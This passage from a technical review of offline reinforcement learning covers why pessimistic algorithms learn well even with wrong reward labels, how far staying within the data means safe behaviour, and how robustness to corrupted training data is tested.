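With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 2{,}000$, the expected discounted number of steps outside the support is at most 0.01 once the dataset is large. This argument simplifies the proof by Li and colleagues, which uses Lagrange multipliers. These are penalties chosen so that solving the penalised problem also solves the constrained one.

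"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" shows that nine algorithms are admissible when their settings make them pessimistic enough, though the proof for MOPO is only a sketch. The nine include ATAC, PSPI and several model-based methods. Some become pessimistic through adversarial training, others by subtracting a penalty or excluding rare actions. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and some apply to slightly modified versions of the algorithms.

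IQL, CQL and the Decision Transformer are not among the nine, so the theory doesn't directly cover their results with wrong rewards. IQL never evaluates an unrecorded action, so nothing in its training lowers the value of a state where the recordings stop. This may be one reason its hoppers usually fell sooner than ATAC's.

### When survival and success coincide

Staying in the data is useful only if the data are good in the right way. Li and colleagues call a data distribution $\mu$ "$\frac{1}{\epsilon}$-positively biased" for a class of rewards if every policy $\pi$ that nearly solves the constrained problem, with any reward from the class, also does well on the true reward $r$. "Nearly" means to within some $\delta \ge 0$, in both reward and constraint, and "well" means

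$$V^\pi_r(d_0) \ge V^{\pi^*}_r(d_0) - \epsilon - O(\delta).$$

$\epsilon$ therefore bounds how much true return the worst of these policies loses compared with the optimum, under the least helpful reward in the class. If that loss is zero, the bias is infinite. Li and colleagues prove that a positive bias exists in three cases.

**The labels are a shaped version of the true reward.** Potential-based shaping picks a number $h(s)$ for each state and adds $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to the reward. Over an episode, the additions cancel except for the first term:

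$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big) = -h(s_0).$$

Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the labels also contain errors of up to $\epsilon_1$ on the data, the loss is at most $2\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_1 = 0.01$, that is 2 points out of a possible 100. Larger errors outside the data's support do little harm, because the learned policy rarely goes there.

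If an optimal policy collected the data, all the recorded actions are optimal. A policy that uses only those actions in the recorded states is then optimal too, whatever reward it was trained with. This supports Shin and colleagues' conjecture about expert datasets.

The result extends to a nearly optimal expert only if the expert is deterministic. Suppose an expert makes a disastrous move 1% of the time. Behaviour cloning would mostly copy the good moves, but the disastrous one is inside the data's support, and a negated reward could lead the learned policy to choose it every time. In practice, count-based penalties also discourage rare actions, so this case may be less severe than a strict division between inside and outside the support implies.

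**Longer trajectories are better.** In a problem with exactly $H$ steps and true rewards between 0 and 1, suppose every full-length recording earns within $H\epsilon'$ of the optimal return. A learned policy either survives and does about as well as those recordings, or leaves the support and loses at most $H$. Its total loss is then at most

$$H \times \text{Prob}(\text{leaving the support}) + H\epsilon'.$$

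For 1,000 steps, a 1% chance of leaving and $\epsilon' = 0.05$, the bound is 10 + 50 = 60 points.

However, a learned policy can join the start of one recording to the end of another, producing an unrecorded trajectory that may be worse than either. Li and colleagues avoid this problem with another sufficient condition, that every recorded action is nearly as good as the best one available in its state. They also suggest that data collection often produces a length bias because people stop a run when something goes wrong.

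The D4RL results allow a rough check of this explanation. The hopper-medium recordings average 44.3 points over 457 steps, so a hopper that kept scoring at that rate for 1,000 steps would score about 97. The hoppers that ATAC trained on wrong rewards stayed up for at least 997 steps on average and scored 92 to 94. The same calculation for walker2d-medium gives 74, and ATAC scored 73 to 77.

Episode lengths also suggest why policies trained with wrong rewards outperformed those trained with the true reward on hopper-medium. With the true reward, ATAC's hopper earned about 12% more per step than with zero reward, but it stayed up for only 808 steps on average. The true reward increases with speed, and the faster hopping was probably less stable.

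On hopper-medium-replay, the calculation predicts a score of 76. ATAC came close with random rewards but scored only 48 with negated ones. Its hoppers stayed up for about 910 steps in both cases, so the reward labels mainly changed how they moved.

Li and colleagues propose estimating a dataset's bias by training policies with zero, random and negated rewards, then dividing the optimal return by the difference between it and the worst policy's return. With ATAC and an optimal score of 100, the estimate is about 12 for hopper-medium and about 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses the same three wrong rewards to check whether a dataset is suitable for testing reward learning. The estimate is useful for benchmarks, but someone without the true reward can't calculate it. It also covers only three rewards, while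 the definition uses the worst result across a whole class of rewards.

### The guarantee

Theorem 1 combines the two conditions. Given enough pessimism, a positively biased dataset and some technical assumptions, the formal version states that, with high probability, the learned policy satisfies

$$V_r^{\pi^*}(d_0) - V_r^{\hat\pi}(d_0) \le \epsilon + O(\iota)$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\text{Prob}\big(\text{the policy has left the support by step } t\big) \le \iota .$$

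The first line limits the loss in true return, and the second limits how often the policy leaves the data. The error $\iota$ equals $\delta + \kappa(\delta) + o(1)$. The last term shrinks as the dataset grows, and $\delta$ shrinks as pessimism increases. $\kappa(\delta)$ is the largest gain in recorded reward that a policy can get by breaking the constraint by up to $\delta$, and the theorem assumes that it goes to zero with $\delta$. The loss $\epsilon$ depends on the data distribution, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

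The second guarantee gives little weight to late steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after step 500 has a combined weight of about 0.7%, so a policy that always left the data at step 500 would still have a value of only 0.007 on this measure. (Whether staying in the data counts as safe is a separate question, taken up in the next section.)

Li and colleagues also prove a version for episodes of fixed length $H$, which limits the probability that the policy ever leaves the data's support. They calculate that a penalty of $2H+1$ is enough to enforce this constraint. They assume that a policy that ever leaves the support does so at least once per episode on average, which is true if nothing in the problem is random. If a risky action leads outside the support only one time in ten, the penalty may have to be about ten times larger.

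By Corollary 1 of the theorem, if the data cover an optimal policy, offline RL can learn a near-optimal policy as long as either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. Li and colleagues call this property "doubly robust", a term from statistics for methods that work if either of two assumptions holds. If both conditions fail, the corollary gives no guarantee, and the algorithm cannot determine from the data which of them holds.

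### How much pessimism is enough?

The theorem requires much more pessimism than the experiments used. An algorithm must be $(K/\delta + 2)$-admissible, where $K$ is an upper limit on $\kappa$. In the worst case, $K$ is $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the algorithm must then allow for rewards of about −2,000 outside the data, which corresponds to a value floor of about −200,000. In the experiments, ATAC's floor was −200 when the labels were no lower than −1.

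ATAC often did well in the experiments, even though they don't meet the theorem's worst-case conditions. The worst case is probably far from typical. The theorem explains how wrong reward labels can produce good policies, but it can't guarantee that a particular trained network will behave well.

More pessimism can also increase the amount of data needed. Li and colleagues' error bound for ATAC is proportional to the range of values allowed and falls with the cube root of the number of records, so doubling the range takes eight times as much data to keep the same bound. They didn't try to make these bounds tight, so the actual increase may be smaller.

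The theory also assumes that the algorithm can find a policy that survives, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore how difficult this is. This is a gap when the algorithm uses neural networks, since CQL collapsed on several datasets even with correct labels once the falls were gone. Continuous states are also a problem, because whether a new posture counts as "inside the data" depends on how the networks generalise from nearby ones.

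Ni, Derman, Jain and colleagues (2025) question whether offline RL needs pessimism at all. In *Long-horizon Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, they propose keeping a probability distribution over the worlds that could have produced the data, and training an agent to maximise its expected reward across them. This challenges pessimism as a design choice but doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' explanation of pessimistic algorithms.

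The survival instinct may not extend to every offline method. In the walking example, suppose the value of whatever follows a fall averages −5 across the plausible worlds. With the negated reward, falling would be worth −4.5 and walking −10, so an agent maximising the average would fall. Dropping pessimism may improve results when the reward labels are right, but it may also remove the protection that the survival instinct provides when they are wrong.

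### Why more varied data can hurt

Adding new kinds of behaviour to a large dataset should help when the reward is correct, because the best surviving policy either stays the same or improves, but it can hurt when the reward is wrong.

In the simplest case, every recorded reward is zero. All policies that stay in the data's support then earn the same recorded reward, so they solve the constrained problem equally well. The guaranteed loss $\epsilon$ must therefore cover whichever of these policies does worst under the true reward. Adding new behaviour to the data can allow worse policies but can't rule any out, so $\epsilon$ can only stay the same or grow.

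The negated reward is harsher because maximising it among the surviving policies means choosing the one with the *lowest* true return. If hopping forward is the only way to survive, the policy still hops forward, but adding recordings of a hopper standing still to the data makes standing still the better choice under the negated reward.

This is why Li and colleagues warn about diverse data. The warning applies when the added variety includes bad ways to survive. Narrow data isn't better in general, because a narrow dataset may leave out the optimal policy, and then even training with the correct reward can't recover it.

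The advice also changes if some of the labels are correct. In *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combine a small labelled dataset with a much larger unlabelled one, because labelled data alone often cover a narrow range of behaviour. They apply pessimism by estimating a lower bound on the reward, which they present as simpler than bounding the value function or the transitions. Under their conditions, adding the unlabelled data is guaranteed to improve the result.

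*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) similarly fits a cautious reward model to the labelled records, uses it to label the rest, and then runs a pessimistic algorithm on all of them. Its guarantee applies when the estimated rewards never exceed the true ones. The error from limited coverage doesn't depend on which records have labels, so the remaining question is which labels would most improve the reward model.

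These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the experiments use different information. Zhu and colleagues can use true labels to learn which of the added behaviours are good, whereas the algorithm in the wrong-reward experiments can use only the limits of the data.

### Biases that new labels can't fix

The survival instinct is just as strong when the data favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose the walking robot's recordings all show a gait that damages the floor, and someone relabels every step with −1 to discourage it. As before, continuing is worth −10 and leaving the data is worth −18, so the robot keeps the damaging gait even though the labels correctly penalise it.

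A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the floor is fixed at −20, leaving the data becomes more attractive than staying once the label is below −1.8 per step, but the robot then does something the data doesn't cover, which may not be a gentler gait. If the floor moves with the lowest label, as in ATAC and PSPI, leaving never becomes more attractive in this example.

Relabelling can work if the data also contain a gentle gait, because the reward can then determine which of two surviving policies the algorithm learns. It fails when the better behaviour is missing from the data. Li and colleagues raise this concern about social biases, such as gender or racial bias. If hospital records never show a certain treatment being offered to one group of patients, a strongly pessimistic algorithm will avoid recommending it to them, whatever reward someone attaches to the records.

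The way a dataset's recordings end can also create a harmful bias. For example, a robot arm's operator might stop recording as soon as the arm finishes a task but not mark the last step as terminal, while recordings of failed attempts continue indefinitely. With a correct reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, a discount factor of 0.9 and a floor of −20, finishing is worth $1 - 18 = -17$ and wandering is worth 0. The policy learns to avoid finishing, even though every reward label is correct.

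Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case because it requires single-policy concentrability, which fails when the data don't show what the optimal policy does after finishing. Marking the last step as terminal would fix this, because finishing would then be worth 1 and the policy would learn to finish. Fixing the gait and hospital-record cases would require adding examples of the better behaviour.

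## Does staying within the data mean behaving safely?

A policy that stays within its data behaves safely only if the data are safe. Li and colleagues go further and call offline RL "intrinsically safe" on safe data, whatever the reward labels are. Their experiments support this claim fairly well for robots that must not fall, but much less well for robots that must avoid hazards.

### Corollary 2

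The formal claim is Corollary 2 of Theorem 1, the result that limits how often a sufficiently pessimistic policy leaves the data support. It applies when the data distribution $\mu$ covers only safe states and some safe policy can stay within the support. Every unsafe state then lies outside the support, so the limit on leaving the data is also a limit on danger:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\text{Prob}\big(\text{the policy has visited an unsafe state by step } t\big) \le \iota .$$

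The corollary does not require a correct reward or a positive data bias, because a policy can stay within the data even if it is useless at its task. It has the same weaknesses as Theorem 1, including the small weight on late steps.

These conditions can be met even if the policy that collected the data was unsafe, because researchers can delete the unsafe states afterwards. Some of the remaining states can also lack a safe way out. Suppose a driving log shows a car approaching a wall too fast to stop, and someone deletes the crash. The approach becomes a dead end, like the lava route in the grid world, and a pessimistic algorithm learns to brake before reaching it. But if every recording in the log ended in a crash, deleting the crashes could leave no policy that stays within the data, and the corollary would then give no guarantee.

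Li and colleagues see a practical advantage in learning from safe data alone. Dedicated safe RL methods usually learn from labelled violations, and in medicine, collecting that data would mean harming patients. It is often more reasonable to step in before a violation and keep only the data from before that point. However, an algorithm trained this way can't tell harmless unfamiliar actions from catastrophic ones, so it avoids both.

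### How danger enters the data support

The simplest way to break the condition that the data cover only safe states is to include a recorded failure. If the data included falls, a hopper could fall immediately and still stay within the data, which is partly why Li and colleagues removed the falls.

An unsafe demonstration is harder to find when it ends well. For example, a log might record drivers who follow the car ahead too closely but never crash. Their recordings run to full length, and searching for accidents would not reveal the problem. If the log contains no other way of driving, the survival instinct keeps the policy following too closely, like the robot with the damaging gait. To prevent this, someone has to recognise close following as unsafe and delete it from the log. The guarantee therefore depends on how that person defines safety and how well they apply the definition.

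### How long the robots stayed up

Episode length directly measures safety for the hopper and the walker2d, because their episodes end early only when the robot falls or comes close to falling. The table gives the mean length, out of 1,000 steps, on hopper-medium-replay. The recorded episodes in this dataset average 197 steps, and episodes under the BC policy average 345.

| Algorithm | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls removed | Zero, falls removed | Random, falls removed | Negated, falls removed |
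|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| PSPI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 996 | 1,000 |
| IQL | 599 | 101 | 223 | 22 | 88 |
| CQL | 802 | 116 | 25 | 218 | 154 |

By this measure, PSPI's apparently stationary hopper, which scored 31.0 when trained with the negated reward, is as safe as the one that scored 101.4 when trained with the true reward. Standing still is harmless for a hopper, but doing nothing can be dangerous for a program that recommends medical treatment, so a measure of safety has to suit the task.

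IQL lasts only 88 steps (standard error 66) with the negated reward. As on walker2d-medium, most of the drop seems to come from removing the falls, because without them IQL lasts only 101 steps (standard error 54) even with correct labels.

Mean episode length can also make a policy look safer than it is. A fall shortens an episode by at most 1,000 steps, so ATAC's average of 910 means that at least 9% of its episodes ended early, and more did if some of the falls came late. PSPI's full-length average comes from 500 test episodes. Even if none ended in a fall, and if the episodes were independent, the data would be compatible with a fall rate of up to about 0.6%, or one fall in 170 episodes.

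Across the ten hopper and walker2d datasets, policies trained by ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards nearly always produce longer episodes than those in the data. The main exception is the PSPI result with the lucky tuning runs, on hopper-medium-expert with random rewards, where episodes lasted 546 steps, compared with 622 in the data. Policies trained by IQL and CQL with wrong rewards rarely achieve long episodes. Li and colleagues chose all these settings by score, so other settings might have produced fewer falls.

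The most surprising result comes from the hopper-random dataset, where ATAC's hopper stayed up for 959 steps with the negated reward, although the recordings last only 22 steps on average. Those short recordings must have contained enough data to learn a stable posture. The walker2d-random recordings are about as short, but ATAC's walker stayed up for only 150 to 231 steps with wrong rewards. That dataset may contain no way of staying upright, in which case Corollary 2 doesn't apply to it.

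A correct reward can make a policy less safe. On hopper-medium, ATAC's hopper moved faster with the true reward, but its episodes were shorter. Removing the falls from the true-reward data raises the average episode only from 808 to 840 steps, so the reward itself seems to shorten the episodes.

### Hazards that do not end the episode

Falling is a favourable test for the survival instinct because a fall ends the recording, so staying within the data also means staying safe. Many other dangers don't end the recording. A robot can drive through a forbidden zone and carry on, and the dataset then includes what happened before, during and after.

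Li and colleagues tested this case on SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot incurs a cost for unsafe behaviour. They used 16 datasets, one for each combination of two robots (a "point" and a "car"), four kinds of task and two levels of difficulty. They deleted every transition with a non-zero cost and ran unmodified ATAC and PSPI on the rest, with three random seeds. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1.

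The comparison uses the best dedicated safe RL algorithm for each task, taken from the benchmark's published results. These algorithms learn from the full dataset, including its cost labels, and are given the cost limit. The table shows the number of safe tasks out of four, with the range of normalised costs in brackets.

| Kind of task | ATAC | PSPI | Best dedicated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
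| Button | 2 (0.82–1.25) | 0 (1.04–1.29) | 0 (1.35–1.60) |
| Circle | 0 (2.79–5.96) | 0 (2.39–5.99) | 1 (0.69–2.53) |
| Goal | 3 (0.94–2.30) | 2 (0.78–2.55) | 3 (0.78–1.31) |
| Push | 4 (0.51–0.96) | 4 (0.75–0.85) | 3 (0.40–1.07) |
| All 16 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

ATAC was safe on nine tasks, PSPI on six and the dedicated algorithms on seven. ATAC's result is good for such a simple method, but the dedicated algorithms earned more reward than ATAC on four of the six tasks where both were safe.

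The gap between nine and seven is too small to show that ATAC is safer. Li and colleagues tried four settings per task and reported the best one's results from the same three runs they used to choose it. Unlike on D4RL, they trained no new agents after choosing, so a lucky choice like PSPI's on hopper-medium-expert would go undetected. Five of ATAC's nine safe results also lie between 0.94 and 1.00, just inside the limit.

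A policy rated "safe" in this test may still do a lot that is unsafe. The benchmark divides the cost per episode by limits of 20, 40 and 80 and averages the results, which is the same as dividing the cost by 34.29. A normalised cost of 1 therefore means about 34 units of cost per episode, well above the strictest limit of 20. ATAC's lowest normalised cost, 0.51, is about 17 units.

Corollary 2, by contrast, is about policies that visit only safe states. Every costly transition had been removed from the data, so a policy that stayed within the support should have had a cost close to zero. No reported ATAC or PSPI policy had a cost near that level. This is partly because Li and colleagues picked the safe setting with the highest reward, which favours policies with costs near the limit. But where no setting was safe, they picked the one with the lowest cost, and on the circle tasks that cost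 was still two to six times the limit.

All these runs used the true reward, so they did not test whether a policy stays safe when the rewards are wrong. The evidence that it does is the theory and the robots that did not fall.

### Deleting steps or deleting whole recordings

Li and colleagues suspect that it is hard to learn a safe policy from the circle datasets, because the dedicated algorithms struggle with them too. Later results suggest that the filter is also part of the problem. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) used the same collection of datasets but kept or discarded whole recordings. One of their baselines applies BC only to recordings whose total cost is within these tasks' budget of 25.

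The table compares unnormalised costs on the five tasks that appear in both papers and on which no ATAC setting was safe. The ATAC column shows Li and colleagues' figures multiplied by 34.29 to undo the normalisation.

| Task | BC on all recordings | BC on recordings within budget | ATAC with costly steps deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 156 | 5 | 96 |
| PointCircle2 | 159 | 44 | 153 |
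| PointGoal2 | 77 | 21 | 79 |
| CarButton1 | 43 | 22 | 43 |
| CarButton2 | 45 | 22 | 42 |

On four of the five tasks, ATAC trained without the costly steps was about as unsafe as BC trained on all the data. The comparison is rough because ATAC, unlike BC, also optimises reward, which may lead its policy towards hazards. But the PointCircle1 data clearly contain enough safe behaviour to learn a safe policy, and ATAC did not learn one after the costly steps were deleted.

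A likely reason is that safe behaviour often takes many steps. A robot that avoids a hazard starts turning well before it gets there. Deleting only the steps inside the hazard leaves the straight approach in the data, along with the drive away on the other side. In theory, pessimism should give the gap a low value, which would lower the value of the steps leading to it. But a neural network may treat the gap as familiar because the data has similar records on both sides, and then it won't give the gap a low value.

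Haroon and Fleming found a similar pattern for BC. Imitating only the safe short segments produced a safe policy on two of 15 tasks, while imitating whole recordings that stayed within the cost budget did so on 12. To rule out errors in the safety signal as the cause, they also weighted individual steps by their exact cost. The resulting half-cheetah policy had a cost of 235 against a budget of 20.

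Filtering whole recordings has limits too. On PointCircle2, BC reached a cost of 44 even though every recording it imitated was within the budget of 25, and on a swimming robot it reached 37 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming conclude that a clean training set does not guarantee a safe policy. This does not contradict Corollary 2, since BC is not pessimistic and a recording within budget can still contain some unsafe steps. But it does mean that anyone who filters a dataset still has to test the policy.

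### When the safety labels are wrong

All of these filters replace the need for correct rewards with a need for correct safety labels. Unlike a wrong reward, a wrong safety label changes which records the filter keeps, and so changes the data support.

Suppose a dataset has 100 records of a shortcut through a hazard, and each has an independent 5% chance of being mislabeled as safe. A filter that removes the records labeled unsafe would leave about five of them. The chance that it removes all 100 is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so the shortcut almost certainly stays within the support. A policy can then enter the hazard while staying within the data.

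Pessimism based on counts still helps a little. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ per step, the shortcut has a penalty of 0.45 because it has five records, while a safe route with 100 records has a penalty of 0.1. The algorithm therefore selects the shortcut once its reward is about 0.35 higher per step. Correct rewards make this more likely, since people and robots tend to take risks that bring higher rewards. Ten times the pessimism would raise the threshold to about 3.5, but this helps only because the errors are random and leave few records of the shortcut. If a faulty sensor never registers a hazard on the shortcut, all 100 of the shortcut's records survive and its penalty is the same as the safe route's.

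Haroon and Fleming found that when unsafe data get through, the policy's safety depends on the learner. Their method scores recordings with a model trained on comparisons of short clips, then checks the selection against 200 correctly labeled recordings. When they aimed for at most 25% unsafe recordings, the selections that passed the check produced safe policies with both BC and the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a Decision Transformer that also takes a cost target. When they allowed 40%, BC was still safe on 22 of 24 selections, but CDT exceeded the budget at least once on every navigation task. BC averages over its data, so the safe majority outweighs the rest, whereas CDT aims for high returns, which unsafe recordings often have. ATAC and PSPI also aim for high reward, so they may respond to unsafe data more like CDT.

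The opposite error, marking safe records as unsafe, can break the condition that some safe policy stays within the data. If a filter wrongly deletes the only recorded way around an obstacle, the data no longer contains a safe option for the robot. Algorithms that learn a cost function instead of filtering have a related problem. According to *DexDICE* (2026), when every record outside a set of known safe demonstrations counts as unsafe, the learned costs exaggerate the unsafe region. The policy then becomes too cautious, or the region's boundary becomes so unreliable that it lets unsafe actions through.

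Few experiments from 2024 to 2026 corrupt the safety labels of an offline dataset and measure how unsafe the policy becomes. The most direct is in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026), which uses a highway simulator where a recording stops when the car comes too close to another vehicle. Its method trains a model to predict these stops and spreads the cost over the earlier steps that made a stop more likely. The paper compares this method with assigning the whole cost to the last step and with a classifier that estimates the danger of each step.

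In one test, the labels of 20% of the recordings were flipped. Unsafe recordings lost their label, and safe ones gained a stop at a random step. In another, the stop was moved by up to 15 steps in either direction. Wrong labels affected violations more under the two simpler methods than under the new one. Returns hardly changed because the recorded rewards were intact, so anyone who checked only the returns would have missed the problem.

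Gelo and colleagues call the flipped labels adversarial, but they chose the recordings at random. An attacker who picked the most harmful ones could presumably do more damage. The test covers one environment with three seeds, and it provides little evidence about the survival instinct because the learning algorithm, BCQ-Lagrangian, explicitly penalizes cost. A direct test would flip some cost labels in SafetyGymnasium before filtering, then train ATAC or PSPI on the remaining data, with true and with wrong rewards.

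Other evidence is more limited. *OSIL* (2026) reports that its method, which infers costs from recordings marked as undesirable, still works when some of those recordings are not costly. Marking safe behaviour as unsafe is usually less dangerous than the reverse error. Haroon and Fleming added errors to their clip comparisons and found that the filter became less precise, though their check never wrongly approved a selection. The check relies on the 200 labels being correct.

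Research on poisoned data, which an attacker has altered on purpose, mostly measures lost reward. For example, *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees for a policy's actions and its expected total reward. A guarantee on reward doesn't limit safety violations that are measured separately, so a policy could keep most of its reward after an attack and still run into hazards.

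## How should robustness to corrupted data be tested?

The claim that an algorithm withstands 30% corruption can mean quite different things in different papers. The result depends on which numbers the researchers altered, how much and by what method, and on how they trained and scored the policy. Some of these choices can change which algorithm looks more robust.

Yang and colleagues designed their protocol to compare existing algorithms with their Robust IQL (RIQL), a version of IQL that limits the influence of extreme value targets. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the protocol to test the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), a Decision Transformer (DT) with added protection against corrupted records.

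| Choice | Yang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Elements altered | state, action, reward, next state | state, action, reward |
| Corruption rate and scale | 30%, 1 | 30%, 1 |
| Main datasets | full medium-replay data for three robots | 10% of the same data, 1% of expert data for a robot hand, full data for kitchen tasks |
| Model guiding the adversarial attacks | EDAC, trained on clean data | IQL, trained on clean data |
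| Training updates | 3 million | 1 million, or 100,000 for DT and RDT |
| Separate settings for | each robot and attacked element | each group of tasks and attacked element |
| Test | 4 seeds, 10 episodes each, clean simulator | the same, plus tests with disturbed observations |

### Which element, and how much

Algorithms such as IQL store data as separate records $(s,a,r,s')$, so the hopper's posture at step 51 appears twice, as the next state in one record and as the state in the following one. Yang and colleagues alter the two copies independently. They argue that this shows which element of a record is most vulnerable, and that errors in storage or memory could affect one copy alone. However, a faulty sensor would normally corrupt both copies.

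Xu and colleagues store whole trajectories, so an altered state appears in both records that include it. If 30% of the states are altered, about 51% of the records contain at least one altered state ($1 - 0.7^2$), which is more than the same nominal rate affects in the original protocol. For a Decision Transformer that reads 20 steps at a time, almost every full-length input contains at least one altered state ($1 - 0.7^{20} \approx 99.9\%$).

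Some combinations of algorithm and attack add no information. DT doesn't use a separate next state, so observation corruption and dynamics corruption are the same attack for it. Yang and colleagues list the same DT score under both headings, so DT's average counts that experiment twice. BC uses neither rewards nor next states, so corrupting them can't affect it.

The corruption scale also needs a definition. For random corruption of a state, Yang and colleagues use

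$$\hat s = s + \lambda \cdot \text{std}(s), \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Uniform}[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the state and $\text{std}(s)$ holds the standard deviation of each value across the dataset. At $\epsilon = 1$, each value moves by at most one standard deviation and typically by about half of one. They treat actions and next states the same way. Because the noise depends on the spread of the data, a scale of 1 means larger errors in a varied dataset than in a narrow one.

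For rewards, a scale of 1 means that the random attack replaces the reward with a number between −30 and 30. By comparison, a hopper moving at two units per second earns about 3 points per step. Yang and colleagues chose this range because smaller random rewards did little harm. They used weaker corruption on AntMaze, a set of maze tasks for a four-legged robot, because the algorithms were more sensitive there. They cut the corruption rate to 20% and the scale for states and next states to 0.3.

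These levels make the comparison informative, but they aren't based on the error rates of real sensors or annotators. People who can estimate the error rate in their own data learn more from tests at several levels than from a test at one. When Yang and colleagues varied the corruption rate from 0 to 50% on walker2d, EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive to 10% corruption in every element except actions.

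The type of error also matters. Independent noise partly averages out over many records, but a miscalibrated sensor shifts every record in the same direction. An algorithm that performs well with independent noise may therefore still fail with a miscalibrated sensor.

### How the adversarial attacks work

For the adversarial attacks, Yang and colleagues first train EDAC on the clean dataset, which gives them a value function $Q_p$ (the average of EDAC's networks) and a policy $\pi_p$. They then pick 30% of the records at random and search for the alteration with the lowest estimated value:

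$$\hat s = \arg\min_x Q_p(x,a), \qquad \hat a = \arg\min_x Q_p(s,x), \qquad \hat s' = \arg\min_x Q_p(x,\pi_p(x)).$$

In each case, $x$ must stay within $\epsilon$ standard deviations of the original in every dimension. The search starts from a random point within those limits and takes 100 small gradient steps to lower the value. After each step, it moves any coordinate outside the limits back to the nearest limit.

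The action attack might replace a recorded gentle torque that kept the hopper upright with a violent one. The recorded outcome stays the same, so the algorithm wrongly attributes the upright posture to the violent torque. The attack on next states changes the recorded outcome instead, making a good action appear to lead to a poor posture.

The adversarial reward attack involves no search. It multiplies the reward in the chosen records by $-\epsilon$, which at scale 1 just reverses the sign. If a share $c$ of the records is chosen at random, the average label for a step with true reward $r$ is

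$$(1-c)\,r + c\,(-\epsilon r) = \big(1 - c(1+\epsilon)\big)\,r .$$

With $c = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the average label is $0.4r$. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so an algorithm that averaged perfectly over many similar records would still learn the right behaviour. Real networks do not average perfectly, and a weaker signal is harder to learn from noisy labels. At $\epsilon = 2$ the average label is only $0.1r$, and IQL's score on walker2d drops to 22.9, from 73.5 at $\epsilon = 1$. An attacker who concentrated the same number of reversed rewards on one kind of behaviour, instead of spreading them evenly, could change which behaviour looks best.

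### Why these attacks don't give a worst case

Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of all datasets an attacker could produce within the permitted rate and scale, and let $J(\mathcal{A}(\tilde D))$ be the true return of the policy that algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ learns from dataset $\tilde D$. For any one attack $\tilde D_0$ in that set,

$$\min_{\tilde D \in \mathcal{B}} J(\mathcal{A}(\tilde D)) \;\le\; J(\mathcal{A}(\tilde D_0)).$$

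A measured score is only an upper limit on the worst-case score, which could be far lower. Finding the worst case directly would mean training a new policy for every candidate dataset. The gradient attacks avoid this by minimising EDAC's value estimate for each record separately. They alter randomly chosen records before training begins, and every algorithm trains on the same altered data.

This limit can be loose. In the main results of Yang and colleagues, which cover seven algorithms and three robots, many scores are higher under the adversarial attack than under random noise.

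| Element | Comparisons | Higher score under the adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|
| State | 21 | 17 |
| Action | 21 | 0 |
| Reward | 18 | 11 |
| Next state | 18 | 3 |

(The last two rows leave out BC, which those attacks can't affect.) Some of the differences are small, but RIQL scored 28.4 on walker2d with random errors in the states and 70.0 with adversarial ones. Every algorithm's average is lower under the adversarial attacks, as Yang and colleagues point out, but the action attack accounts for much of the difference.

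An attack that uses the tested algorithm's own value function can also miss the worst case. When states in the hopper data were corrupted, EDAC scored 1.0 under random noise and 36.2 under the attack guided by EDAC. The attack finds states that a cleanly trained EDAC agent assigns low values to, but these may not be the states that do the most damage when a new EDAC agent is trained on them.

The size of the errors is part of the explanation for the rewards. Reversing a reward of 3 creates an error of 6, while replacing it with a random number between −30 and 30 creates an average error of about 15.

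Xu and colleagues guide their attacks with IQL instead of EDAC, so the adversarial scores in the two papers come from different attacks. Neither attack is fitted to DT, which has no value function, and its good results may partly reflect that mismatch. A more demanding test would design a separate attack for each algorithm, using that algorithm's own training process, and report the lowest score found. Even that would be an upper limit, and only a proof can rule out a worse attack. (Such guarantees are the subject of a later section.)

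### The dataset and the wrong-reward control

Yang and colleagues mainly use medium-replay data because they think its mixture of policies makes it more like real data. They repeat the random attacks on medium-expert data.

Xu and colleagues argue that corruption matters more when data are scarce. Their 10% sample leaves 204 of the hopper's 2,041 trajectories and only 20 of the halfcheetah's. On this sample, DT outscores RIQL by about 7 points on average across the three robots, compared with about 2 points on the full data. But the main results don't include scores for clean data, so a low score could come from the corruption or from having only 20 trajectories. Two extra runs would help separate these causes, one on the same sample before corruption and one on only the records that the attack left intact.

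Tests of reward corruption need a further control, because the survival instinct can produce a good score without any correct labels. Li and colleagues suggest running every algorithm with the three wrong rewards as well, which also yields their estimate of the dataset's positive bias:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\big\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\; 0\big\}}.$$

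The $J$ terms are true returns, and $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. The table gives the result for ATAC on five datasets, again with $\hat J^*$ set to 100.

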